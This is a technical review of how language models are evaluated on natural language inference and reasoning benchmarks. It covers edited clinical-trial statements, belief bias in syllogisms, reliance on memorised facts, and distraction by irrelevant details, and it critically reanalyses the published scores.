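NLI4CT-P, a dataset by Jullien and colleagues, uses edited statements for testing. Each premise is a section of a breast cancer trial report, and each statement either describes that trial or compares it with another. The label is either entailment or contradiction.

The researchers started with 500 test statements and planned to make three versions of each for every type of edit, but many statements contain no numbers to change. ChatGPT wrote most of the edits, and people corrected or discarded them. The table shows all five edits to one statement that the report entails, which is that the trial protocol lasts 14 days.

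| Edit | Result | Correct answer | Edits of this type in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The treatment plan "has a duration of 14 days" | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Appended definition | A definition of "lacks energy", then the original statement | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Numerical paraphrase | The protocol lasts "2 weeks" | Entailment | 224 |
| Contradiction rephrasing | The protocol "spans an entire year" | Contradiction | 1,500 |
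| Numerical contradiction | The protocol lasts "3 hours" | Contradiction | 276 |

The 5,000 edited statements are not all independent tests. For example, the 224 numerical paraphrases come from only 90 originals, according to *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024). A system that misreads one report may therefore fail several items.

Jullien and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Let *y* be an original statement and *x* an edited version, and let *f* be 1 if the system answers "entailment" and 0 if it answers "contradiction". Then

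Faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ |f(y) − f(x)|

where the sum runs over the *N* edited statements whose correct label changed and whose original the system judged correctly. For edits that leave the correct label as it was,

Consistency = (1/N) · Σ (1 − |f(y) − f(x)|)

where *N* is now the number of those edits. Consistency does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

Suppose three systems all answer "entailment" to the original statement about 14 days. The table shows how they would score on the five edits of that statement, and why neither score means much alone.

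| Answers to the five edits | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always the opposite of the original answer | 2/2 = 1 | 0/3 = 0 |
| Always the same as the original answer | 0/2 = 0 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Always correct | 2/2 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |

### Systems with similar F1 scores

The organisers received descriptions of 25 systems. They computed F1 on the 500 original statements, and faithfulness and consistency on the edited ones. The published consistency scores were wrong. The organisers explain in an *Erratum* (2024) that their program had compared each answer with the correct label instead of with the system's answer to the original statement, so the scores measured accuracy on label-preserving edits. The table shows some of the results, with the team names in brackets.

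| System | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency, as published | Consistency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Edinburgh) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (NYCU-NLP) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| SciFive (iML) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Pro (IITK) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| BART (Concordia) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

SciFive and Gemini Pro have almost the same F1, but SciFive's faithfulness is less than a third of Gemini Pro's. SciFive's corrected consistency is about as high as GPT-4's, probably because it rarely changed its answer. BART's scores are close to those of the constant system in the worked example.

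BART's F1 looks respectable only because the original statements are an easy target for a constant answer. The label counts suggest that roughly half of them are entailments. A system that always answers "entailment" then has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. SciFive did barely better than that. (The organisers call their score macro F1, which averages over both labels and would give such a system only 0.33. BART's 0.66 implies that they actually reported F1 for entailment.)

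The correction also reverses a comparison in the overview. Jullien and colleagues had reported that systems scored higher on average for faithfulness (0.719) than for consistency (0.67). The corrected consistency scores average about 0.78, although the erratum states that the paper's overall conclusions are unchanged.

Faithfulness may have a similar error. By the formula, *N* should vary between systems, since each gets different originals right. But all 29 faithfulness scores reported in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Gema, Hong and colleagues, 2024) correspond to a whole number of statements out of 864, which is the total number of label-altering edits after excluding the 4,136 label-preserving ones. The program therefore seems to have counted all the label-altering statements for every system.

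It probably also checked whether the answers were correct rather than whether they had changed. Gema and colleagues' version of Meditron-7B, a medical language model, scored 0.956 on faithfulness, slightly above GPT-4, but had an F1 of only 0.198. With an F1 that low, it must have answered "contradiction" to most of the originals that were entailments. To change its answer on 96% of the altered statements, it would then have had to label most of them entailments, which would be odd for a model that so rarely gave that answer. If the score is accuracy, the result is easy to explain, because "contradiction" is the right answer to most altered statements. According to the erratum, however, only consistency was affected.

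### Which edits cause errors

If both published scores are accuracies, GPT-4 was right on roughly 819 of the 864 label-altering edits (95%) and 3,207 of the 4,136 label-preserving ones (78%). A general tendency to answer "contradiction" would produce the same gap, so GPT-4 may not be better at noticing a change of meaning than at recognising a paraphrase.

The FZI-WIM system, which shared the highest F1 in the competition (0.80), did worse on appended definitions and numerical paraphrases than on other label-preserving edits. It generates ten lines of reasoning for each item. For one statement with an irrelevant definition appended, seven ended in "contradiction" and three in the correct answer, "entailment".

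The rules of the dataset may have encouraged this error. The dataset has only two labels, with no "neutral" for a statement that the report neither supports nor rules out. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, describe the convention of treating missing evidence as evidence against the statement. For example, the statement that a trial has two cohorts counts as a contradiction if the report describes only one treatment and mentions no cohorts. A system that applied this convention to an appended definition would also answer "contradiction", even if the definition had not distracted it.

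Even a breakdown of F1 by edit can miss changes in individual answers, because errors in both directions can cancel out. *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes its RoBERTa classifier as stable, since its F1 was similar for paraphrases and appended definitions. But the team's competition entry, also based on RoBERTa, had a corrected consistency of only 0.59, meaning that it gave a different answer after about two in five of the edits that should have made no difference.

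### Faults in the edits

An edit doesn't always change the label as intended. In *DISCO*, paid annotators labelled edited items without seeing the originals. Their majority label matched the intended one for 82.6% of the edits written by people and 83.1% of those written by GPT-3. If the annotators were right, a model that labelled every item correctly would be marked wrong on about one in six.

In NLI4CT-P, Jullien and colleagues label every contradiction rephrasing as a contradiction because it contradicts the original statement. This is valid only if the report entails the original statement. If the report gives 14 days and the original statement wrongly gives a year, a rephrasing with "14 days" contradicts the original statement but agrees with the report. The stated rule would mislabel such cases, though the human review may have removed them.

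Hypotheses written by language models also contain cues that reveal the correct label. Proebsting and Poliak had three models write hypotheses using the instructions given to the SNLI writers, then trained classifiers on those hypotheses alone.

| Author of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 96 |

When asked for a contradiction, GPT-4 very often wrote that the people in the photo were swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its roughly 134,000 hypotheses, only a third of which were meant to be contradictions. A classifier trained on human hypotheses was 88% accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% accurate on other human ones, where chance would be about 33%. GPT-4's hypotheses therefore share some patterns with the human ones.

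Checking the labels would not have revealed this, because a hypothesis about a swimming pool can be correctly labelled a contradiction without testing whether a model read the premise. The researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 92.7% of those in SNLI.

This is a concern for NLI4CT-P because ChatGPT wrote most of its edits, and all of them change the statement and leave the report unchanged. Jullien and colleagues kept the edits out of the training data so that systems could not learn their patterns. Several teams generated similar edits for training anyway, and systems trained with additional data scored 0.13 higher on faithfulness on average. These systems may have learned to read more carefully or to recognise how a language model writes a contradiction. A hypothesis-only baseline on the edited statements would help to distinguish between these explanations.

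Researchers continue to study giveaways in 2026. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds "not", "nobody" and "never" among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI, and describes a way to train models to rely less on them. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test about Southeast Asian cultures, two models based on Gemma 3 had F1 scores of only 21% to 29% when given the hypothesis alone, compared with 77% to 88% when given both sentences.

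SEA-NLI concludes that its test is robust against simple giveaways, since a random guess would score 33%. But that conclusion is secure only if the models had a chance to learn the dataset's patterns, as a trained hypothesis-only classifier does. A model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing would have an F1 of about 17% on balanced data, whether or not the hypotheses contained giveaways.

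### Errors without a memorised fact

A system that fails an edited item has not necessarily answered from memory. It may have misread a table or got a calculation wrong. One statement in the clinical data claims that every patient in one cohort receives more of a drug than any patient in another. The report gives the doses as 0.04 and 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight. To reach the label, a reader has to assume a plausible range of weights:

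0.04 × 40 kg = 1.6 mg, and 0.01 × 150 kg = 1.5 mg

Even the lightest patient in the first cohort receives more than the heaviest in the second, so the answer is "entailment". A model needs general knowledge about body weight to work this out, and no memorised fact conflicts with the report. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* sorts the test items by the reasoning they require and finds that those requiring such multi-step calculations are the hardest.

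How the prompt organises the reasoning also has a large effect. Prompts that had the models reason step by step or in defined actions raised F1 by up to 14 points over a plain prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.643 with the plain prompt. Since a prompt doesn't change what a model has stored, missing knowledge alone can't explain these errors, though a better prompt might also make a model rely less on its stored knowledge.

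Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, try to separate knowledge from inference. In one item, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the statement is that this will improve blood sugar control and protect the kidneys in the long term. A paired question asks whether the dose is unsafe for such a patient. Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 91.8% of the paired questions correctly but 25% of the inference items.

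The gap shows that a model can fail an item despite having the relevant knowledge, but it probably overstates how badly the models reason. Each of the four kinds of reasoning had only ten items, and the paired questions are easier because they state the relevant fact and have only two possible answers. Some labels are also doubtful. In another item, 40% of wounds healed in a drug trial without a comparison group, and the statement is that the drug speeds up healing. The researchers' template labels such statements as contradictions, but their discussion treats "neutral" as correct. By their own definition, "neutral" is right, since the drug may or may not have helped.

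Similar failures occur outside NLI. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) changed a single unit or reversed a condition in programming tasks, and fewer than half of the six models adapted their code. The models may be falling back on memorised templates, as the paper suggests, but a model that overlooked the changed word would produce the same code.

Edited inference items therefore show whether a model's answer follows the meaning of the text, but not why an answer fails to. A model is unlikely to have memorised how long the treatment in one trial lasted. When Gema and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first half of the test statements, it could rarely complete them, but they did not run this check on the trial reports, which are public. To attribute an error to memory, a researcher would also have to know whether the model already treated the hypothesis as true.

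## Reasoning from premises that contradict what the model knows

A model may answer "entailment" only because it recognises the hypothesis as true, without inferring it from the premise. To separate inference from recall, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, ask the model whether the hypothesis is true by itself, then replace the premise with a random one, and then replace the names. They tested LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and an early version of GPT-3.5. These models are several generations old, so the test design is now more useful than the scores.

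### The same hypothesis after a random premise

The test pairs come from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis name the same two things and differ only in the relation between those things. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but not the other way round. McKenna and colleagues used 1,784 of these one-directional pairs, half of which are entailments.

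To check whether a model already labeled a hypothesis as true, they showed it the hypothesis without the premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. Unlike a hypothesis-only baseline, this check requires no training. On the original pairs, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 77.6% of the hypotheses it had labeled true and 63.6% of the others. This difference does not prove that GPT-3.5 relied on recall, because true hypotheses might follow from their premises more often.

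The researchers therefore replaced the relation in each premise with a random one that fits the same types of entities. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not, even though the hypothesis is still true. GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it classified as true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Those two models were trained only to predict text, so McKenna and colleagues attribute this "attestation bias" to pretraining.

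The control is imperfect. The researchers report in a footnote that when they inspected the new pairs, 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, and another 3.8% were undecidable. If these pairs were spread evenly between hypotheses the model believed and those it didn't, and GPT-3.5 accepted all of them, its real error rates would be about 35% and 10%, and the ratio would rise to 3.4. But vague hypotheses are easier to entail and more likely to be true, so the accidental entailments may be concentrated among the hypotheses the model believed. In that case, they would account for part of the gap.

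Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. Its error rates were then 39.0% and 17.6%, still a ratio of 2.2, and it answered "entailment" slightly less often in general.

### The same inference with new names

The third step replaces the names in each example, which removes the known fact but keeps the inference. "India exports rice" becomes either "location X exports food Y" or a statement with real but randomly chosen names, such as "Helsinki exports Granny Smith". The premise gets the same replacements, so the correct label stays the same. McKenna and colleagues took the random names from either the rarest 5% or the most common 5% in a large collection of news. The table shows recall on the true entailments, in percent.

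| Names | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare random names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common random names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5 missed 8% of the entailments with the original names and 45% with common random ones, but the precision of its "entailment" answers rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Since half the pairs are entailments, these figures imply that it answered "entailment" for about 74% of all pairs with the original names and 40% with common random ones. Its overall accuracy would have fallen only from about 68% to 65%. The new names mainly made the model answer "entailment" less often, whether or not the pair was an entailment, as one would expect if familiar facts had been prompting that answer.

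McKenna and colleagues conclude that names act as an index to memorised statements, and that a model reasons less well about things that appear often in its training data. The low recall with common names has another possible cause. A model trained on a lot of text about Helsinki may have learned that the city does not export apples, and may reject the hypothesis because it seems false. Memory would still be interfering, but through information that contradicts the hypothesis rather than the loss of information that supports it.

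Models can also make the same error without a fact to recall. Another experiment combined random premises with placeholders, after which GPT-3.5 considered only two hypotheses true. The models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. This difference in frequency does not determine whether one sentence entails another, but it is a useful hint in ordinary text because specific expressions tend to be rarer than general ones. For instance, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol".

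### When memory and the correct label disagree

McKenna and colleagues measured the harm by dividing the pairs according to whether the model's belief about the hypothesis matched the correct label. It matches for "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube", because the hypothesis is true and follows from the premise. In the reverse pair, the hypothesis that Google bought YouTube is true but does not follow, since a company can own something it never bought.

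The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model's confidence separates entailments from other pairs. The researchers rescaled it so that guessing gets 0 and perfect separation gets 100.

| Model | Memory agrees with label | Memory disagrees | Agrees, with placeholders | Disagrees, with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
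| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

GPT-3.5 therefore appears to classify well on one part of the test but little better than chance on the other, which contains nearly half of the pairs (837 of 1,784).

In this division, the same model supplies both the belief and the inference, so a quirk in how it responds to a certain wording could affect both. The researchers repeated the analysis using a majority vote of the three models as the measure of belief. GPT-3.5's scores became 70.8 and 23.5, so its gap shrank from 74 points to 47, while the gaps for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly. Some of GPT-3.5's original gap, but less than half, was therefore specific to that model.

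The effect was also weaker on RTE-1, an older NLI dataset with longer and more varied sentences. PaLM scored 87.1 when memory agreed with the label and 83.4 when it did not, but GPT-3.5 still dropped from 84.6 to 47.5.

In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found an even sharper split when they tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3 70B on Levy/Holt without worked examples. Both models scored just over 80 when memory agreed with the label and almost zero when it did not. Replacing the names with their types raised the near-zero scores only to 0.5 and 2.4. The models could no longer recall the particular fact, so something besides recall must have contributed to these failures.

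Their partial remedy is to use premises that match the model's stored knowledge. If a premise is true and entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis is also true, so answering from memory gives the correct label. For "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay", the model might generate a version about horses and judge that instead. Averaging over about ten such versions raised Llama 3's score on the difficult pairs from 0.0 to 23.8 but lowered its score on the easy ones from 81.1 to 69.6. The method cannot be fully reliable, because a hypothesis may be true in all ten versions without following from the premise.

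### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Syllogisms offer a stricter test, because logic alone settles whether the conclusion follows. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, include this one:

1. All mammals walk.
2. Whales are mammals.
3. Therefore whales walk.

If every mammal walks and every whale is a mammal, then every whale walks. This argument is valid even though its first premise and its conclusion are false. A model that rejects it because whales swim has judged whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises.

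The opposite error is to accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" as valid. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. An argument of the same form can have true premises and a false conclusion: "All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects". Psychologists have studied both errors in people since the 1980s under the name "belief bias".

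Poddar and colleagues wrote 40 syllogisms and made three further versions of each, with invented words such as "blargs", with the premises reversed, or with both changes. They tested 14 models and defined the bias as

Bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

It averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from −13.7 to +46.9. However, the researchers counted conclusions with invented words, such as "blargs", as unbelievable, although people have no prior beliefs about invented things. The researchers' totals imply the following numbers of items.

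| | Believable | Unbelievable or invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A model that called every argument invalid would be right on 64 of the 82 items where logic and "belief" agree (78%) and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict (26%). The 52-point difference would count as bias even though the content of the arguments had no effect on the model's answers. The published precision and recall are enough to calculate the bias each model would show if content had no effect on its errors.

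| Model | Reported bias | Bias expected without any effect of content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | about +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | about +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | about +30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | about −25 |

Most of Llama 3.2 3B's apparent belief bias comes from its tendency to answer "invalid". Gemma accepted too many arguments of every kind. Without an adjustment for this, it seems to have the reverse of a belief bias, but with the adjustment, believable content did influence its answers. The strongest models had almost no bias with or without the adjustment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was right on 100.0% of the items where logic and belief agreed and 99.2% of those where they conflicted.

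Using equal numbers of syllogisms in all four groups would avoid the problem. A SemEval competition in 2026 used such a set, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes as 960 syllogisms balanced by validity and believability. The scoring rewarded accuracy and penalised a "content effect", the influence of believability on a system's answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect for Qwen3-4B, a small model, but adds that on a small test sample the scoring could heavily penalise an accurate system with little bias.

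Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score on judging validity using a system that extracts the form of each syllogism, partly with a language model, and looks it up in a table of the 24 classically valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also reduced the content effect by rewriting arguments as abstract structures. Such systems are useful, but looking up validity in a table leaves little for the language model to infer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) instead looks for what causes the effect in models' internal representations.

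Belief also affects reasoning about duties and permissions. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, filled the same logical patterns with sensible content, content that contradicts common sense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and nonsense. In their single-premise task, GPT-4o was right on 94.0% of the sensible problems, 87.3% of the nonsense ones and 72.3% of those that contradicted common sense. The nonsense score falls between the other two, which suggests that familiar content helped and contrary content hurt.

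The scores reported for Microsoft's Phi-4, 75.9% on sensible content and 88.0% on contrary content, are almost certainly in the wrong columns. The other models' percentages imply 200 sensible problems and 220 contrary ones, and Phi-4's scores correspond to whole numbers of problems only if they are swapped. Once they are swapped, Phi-4 shows the usual effect instead of appearing to be an exception.

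### Worlds in which cats are not felines

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to other forms of argument and longer chains. Its CounterLogic dataset starts from ten sets of three nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Software turns these into true statements ("All cats are felines") and false ones ("Some cats are not felines"), inserts them into nine logical forms, and lengthens some arguments with extra steps. GPT-4o then rewrites each argument as a short text and a question. Half of the 1,800 items are valid, and half have a conclusion that agrees with common knowledge.

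In one example, the premises are that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. The question is whether any cars are not vehicles. The second premise makes the "then" part false, so the "if" part must be false too, and the answer is yes. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly answered no. When the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles", which leaves the logic unchanged, it correctly answered that some vehicles are not cars.

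Across 11 models and six datasets, accuracy on valid arguments averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with the model's knowledge and 58% when the two conflicted, although the prompts told models to judge only what follows from the premises. Results differed greatly between datasets. The figures below are averages of the published scores for the 11 models, in percent.

| Dataset | Conclusion agrees with knowledge | Conclusion conflicts | Gap |
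|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical syllogisms | 95.7 | 68.5 | 27 |
| LogicBench | 81.5 | 63.7 | 18 |
| FOLIO | 88.5 | 73.1 | 15 |
| KNOT, implicit | 32.3 | 19.1 | 13 |
| KNOT, explicit | 58.9 | 54.7 | 4 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6 | 71.3 | 4 |

On CounterLogic, the set with the tightest controls, the gap is only about four points. The syllogisms also came with believability labels. For the other four sets, the researchers used the tested model's own judgement of whether the conclusion was true. A model may say that a claim about a person invented for a story is not true simply because it has no information about them, so some of these "conflicts" may not contradict anything the model knows.

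Joishy and colleagues report that the gap on CounterLogic did not grow with the number of steps. It exceeded 30 points for two of the nine forms, both of which involve negation. One of them is the disjunctive syllogism, in which "p or q" and "not p" imply "q". For example, "Either all cats are Siamese or all dogs are Labradors" and "Some cats are not Siamese" imply that all dogs are Labradors. Since the nine forms are equally common and the average gap is about four points, models must have done slightly better on conflicting conclusions, on average, across the other seven forms. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the failure affects every form.

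The researchers also tested a remedy called Flag & Reason. They first asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct, then presented the argument in a second prompt after it had answered. This halved the average gap to 7 points and raised accuracy by about 4 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on valid syllogisms with false conclusions rose from 76.1% to 99.8%. Putting both questions in one prompt had no benefit.

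Joishy and colleagues infer that the first question helps a model set its knowledge aside. They may be right, but for some models the method replaced one bias with another. On valid LogicBench items, Llama 3.1 8B went from 62.5% to 42.7% for agreeing conclusions and from 57.9% to 87.6% for conflicting ones. The new gap between agreeing and conflicting conclusions, −45 points, lowers the average gap even though the model's answers depend more on content than before.

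### Several new facts in one chain

Counterfactual tests use false premises. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, instead give a model correct facts that it has wrong or does not know, and ask a question that requires combining several of them. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 500 questions in each of three settings.

| Setting | Example | Required facts per question, on average |
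|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic | Where was the spouse of the UK's prime minister born? | 4.0 |
| Coding | Write a function for the current version of a library | 3.8 |
| Mathematical | Find the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6 | 5.2 |

In the first example, a model trained before July 2024 may still have Rishi Sunak as prime minister instead of Keir Starmer. In the second, it may use a command that the library has since removed. The triangle requires an intermediate step, finding the height:

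√(5² − 3²) = 4, so the area is ½ · 6 · 4 = 12

The researchers first ask the model about each required fact separately, ten times, and count the fact as known if the correct answer is the most frequent one. The model then answers the full question twice, once without help and once with the facts it did not know. A language model judges whether the reasoning contains every required fact and whether the final answer is correct, except in code tasks, where running the program determines correctness. A response that meets both conditions is a "holistic pass". The table shows the percentage of holistic passes without and with the missing facts.

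| Model | Encyclopaedic | Coding | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

When correct facts were simply added to the prompt, no model's score fell by more than 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, although the paper emphasises that correct facts can make performance worse. The Qwen and GPT models improved greatly on encyclopaedic questions. Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers rose from 26.8% to 91.6%, while Llama's rose only from 32.6% to 34.0%. A tendency to stick to memorised answers seems unlikely to explain so large a difference, and Llama may have had trouble with the format of the prompt.

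TRACK also counts a fact as a conflict if the model merely lacks it, and many of the encyclopaedic facts are newer than the models' training data. Feng and colleagues found that models almost never answered correctly when asked about unknown facts, and inferred that models are clearly aware of what they do not know. But ten identical wrong answers and ten different wrong guesses would both score zero, and only the identical answers suggest a stored belief that could resist correction. Semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers agree, would distinguish the two cases.

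### Where the chains fail

Feng and colleagues count the first required fact missing from the reasoning as a direct failure and any later missing fact as error propagation. Depending on the setting, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts and error propagation made up 7.6% to 32.2%. Direct failures included facts that the model knew when asked about them separately. A model that starts from the wrong prime minister will usually also name the wrong spouse and birthplace, so one error can leave three facts missing from the reasoning.

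A model can leave out a fact and still reason correctly. Two language models used to check the benchmark rated only 88% of its facts as necessary. If the unnecessary facts were scattered at random, about 40% of questions with four facts would contain at least one, and a model that reasonably left it out would fail.

In coding, the main difficulty is programming rather than memory. OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required facts on 77.0% of the problems but achieved a holistic pass on only 40.6%, so it often had the right commands and still wrote programs that failed.

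The smaller models also performed poorly when the prompt included facts that belonged to other questions. When the prompt combined the missing facts for all 500 encyclopaedic questions, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Reasoning in writing should help a model keep to the premises, but prompting for it is not enough. The gaps that Joishy and colleagues found all come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models were told to ignore plausibility and given up to 512 tokens to reason about a syllogism, but their reasoning often justified the believable answer anyway.

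Ozeki and colleagues found that the effect of step-by-step prompting varied by model. On syllogisms about what is certain or possible, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.9% to 76.9% but lowered Phi-4's from 75.2% to 66.3%. Poddar and colleagues found no benefit, but their prompt told models to think step by step and then respond with exactly one word, so a model that obeyed could not write out any steps.

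Models trained to reason at length before answering do better on simple syllogisms. In tests by Joishy and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.7% on valid syllogisms whether or not the conclusion was believable, and a 70B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.6% and 97.6%. But on FOLIO, o3-mini's score dropped from 90.9% to 76.1% when the conclusion conflicted with its knowledge, and the distilled model's dropped from 94.6% to 79.3%.

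Longer thinking had mixed effects on TRACK. With the missing facts in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B answered 90.9% of encyclopaedic questions correctly without extended thinking and only 51.2% with it. In mathematics, extended thinking raised its share of correct answers from 57.6% to 75.6%, but its holistic passes fell from 49.2% to 7.1% because its reasoning often left out steps that the benchmark required. Holistic passes alone would not show that its answers had improved.

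Feng and colleagues assume that o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini have the same knowledge, and treat o4-mini as a version of GPT-4.1-mini that thinks for longer. When given the missing facts, the two models gave almost the same share of correct answers in all three settings. O4-mini's holistic scores were therefore higher mostly because its reasoning contained more of the required facts.

*DERELAB* (August 2026) tests newer models on conclusions that later evidence can overturn. For example, someone told that Tweety is a bird may infer that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that inference after learning that Tweety is a penguin. Models tended to keep their earlier conclusions, and this bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. This is encouraging, but it is a result for one model, and the conclusions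 being tested came from earlier in the task rather than from training.

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Plain syllogisms would probably reveal little about them, since Gemini 2.5 Flash already judged 99.6% of Poddar and colleagues' items correctly in 2025. FOLIO and LogicBench, where the reasoning models still had gaps, would be more informative, but someone would first have to label which conclusions contradict common knowledge.

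## Adding details that do not bear on the answer

A text can also cause a model to answer wrongly without contradicting anything. To test for this, researchers add a detail that doesn't change the correct answer, such as the definitions appended to clinical statements. If the model's answer changes anyway, the added text caused the change, and a conflict with a memorised fact can't explain it.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, give an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. His total is

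44 + 58 + 2 · 44 = 190

The researchers then add that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the total is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

### One extra sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, an early test of this kind. The researchers chose 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, each of which at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They then used templates to create 58,052 versions of these problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. The sentence could be on or off topic, could mention a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and could contain a number similar in size to those in the problem or very different. They tested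 models on a sample of 4,000 versions.

In one item, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence is that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. (This is an unlucky choice of number, since a model that copied it would get the right answer.)

The table shows the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model, in percent. In the last column, a problem counts as solved only if Codex answered correctly whichever sentence was added.

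| Prompting method | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Right for every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Dividing the problem into smaller ones | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Writing a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |

The last column is a harsh measure because each problem had about 40 versions in the sample. A model that got 98% of versions right, with its errors scattered at random, would solve only about 45% of problems in all 40 versions.

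The scores in the first column may also be too high. Codex solved only 60.3% of a broader set of GSM8K problems with the same step-by-step prompt. Choosing problems that some method had already solved favours lucky successes, and even a harmless rewording might have turned a few of them into failures. Testing the same problems with a harmless rewording instead of the extra sentence would show how much of the drop was due to distraction.

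Still, the content of the added sentence mattered. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 sampled answers raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could nearly always reach the correct answer but often gave a wrong one.

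### Are the added clauses really irrelevant?

The kiwi problem comes from GSM-NoOp, a set of problems in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that look relevant but do not affect the answer. They filled each of 100 problem templates with 50 combinations of names and numbers. For most models, the drops in accuracy were much larger than those in GSM-IC.

| Model | Without the clause (%) | With the clause (%) |
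|---|---|---|
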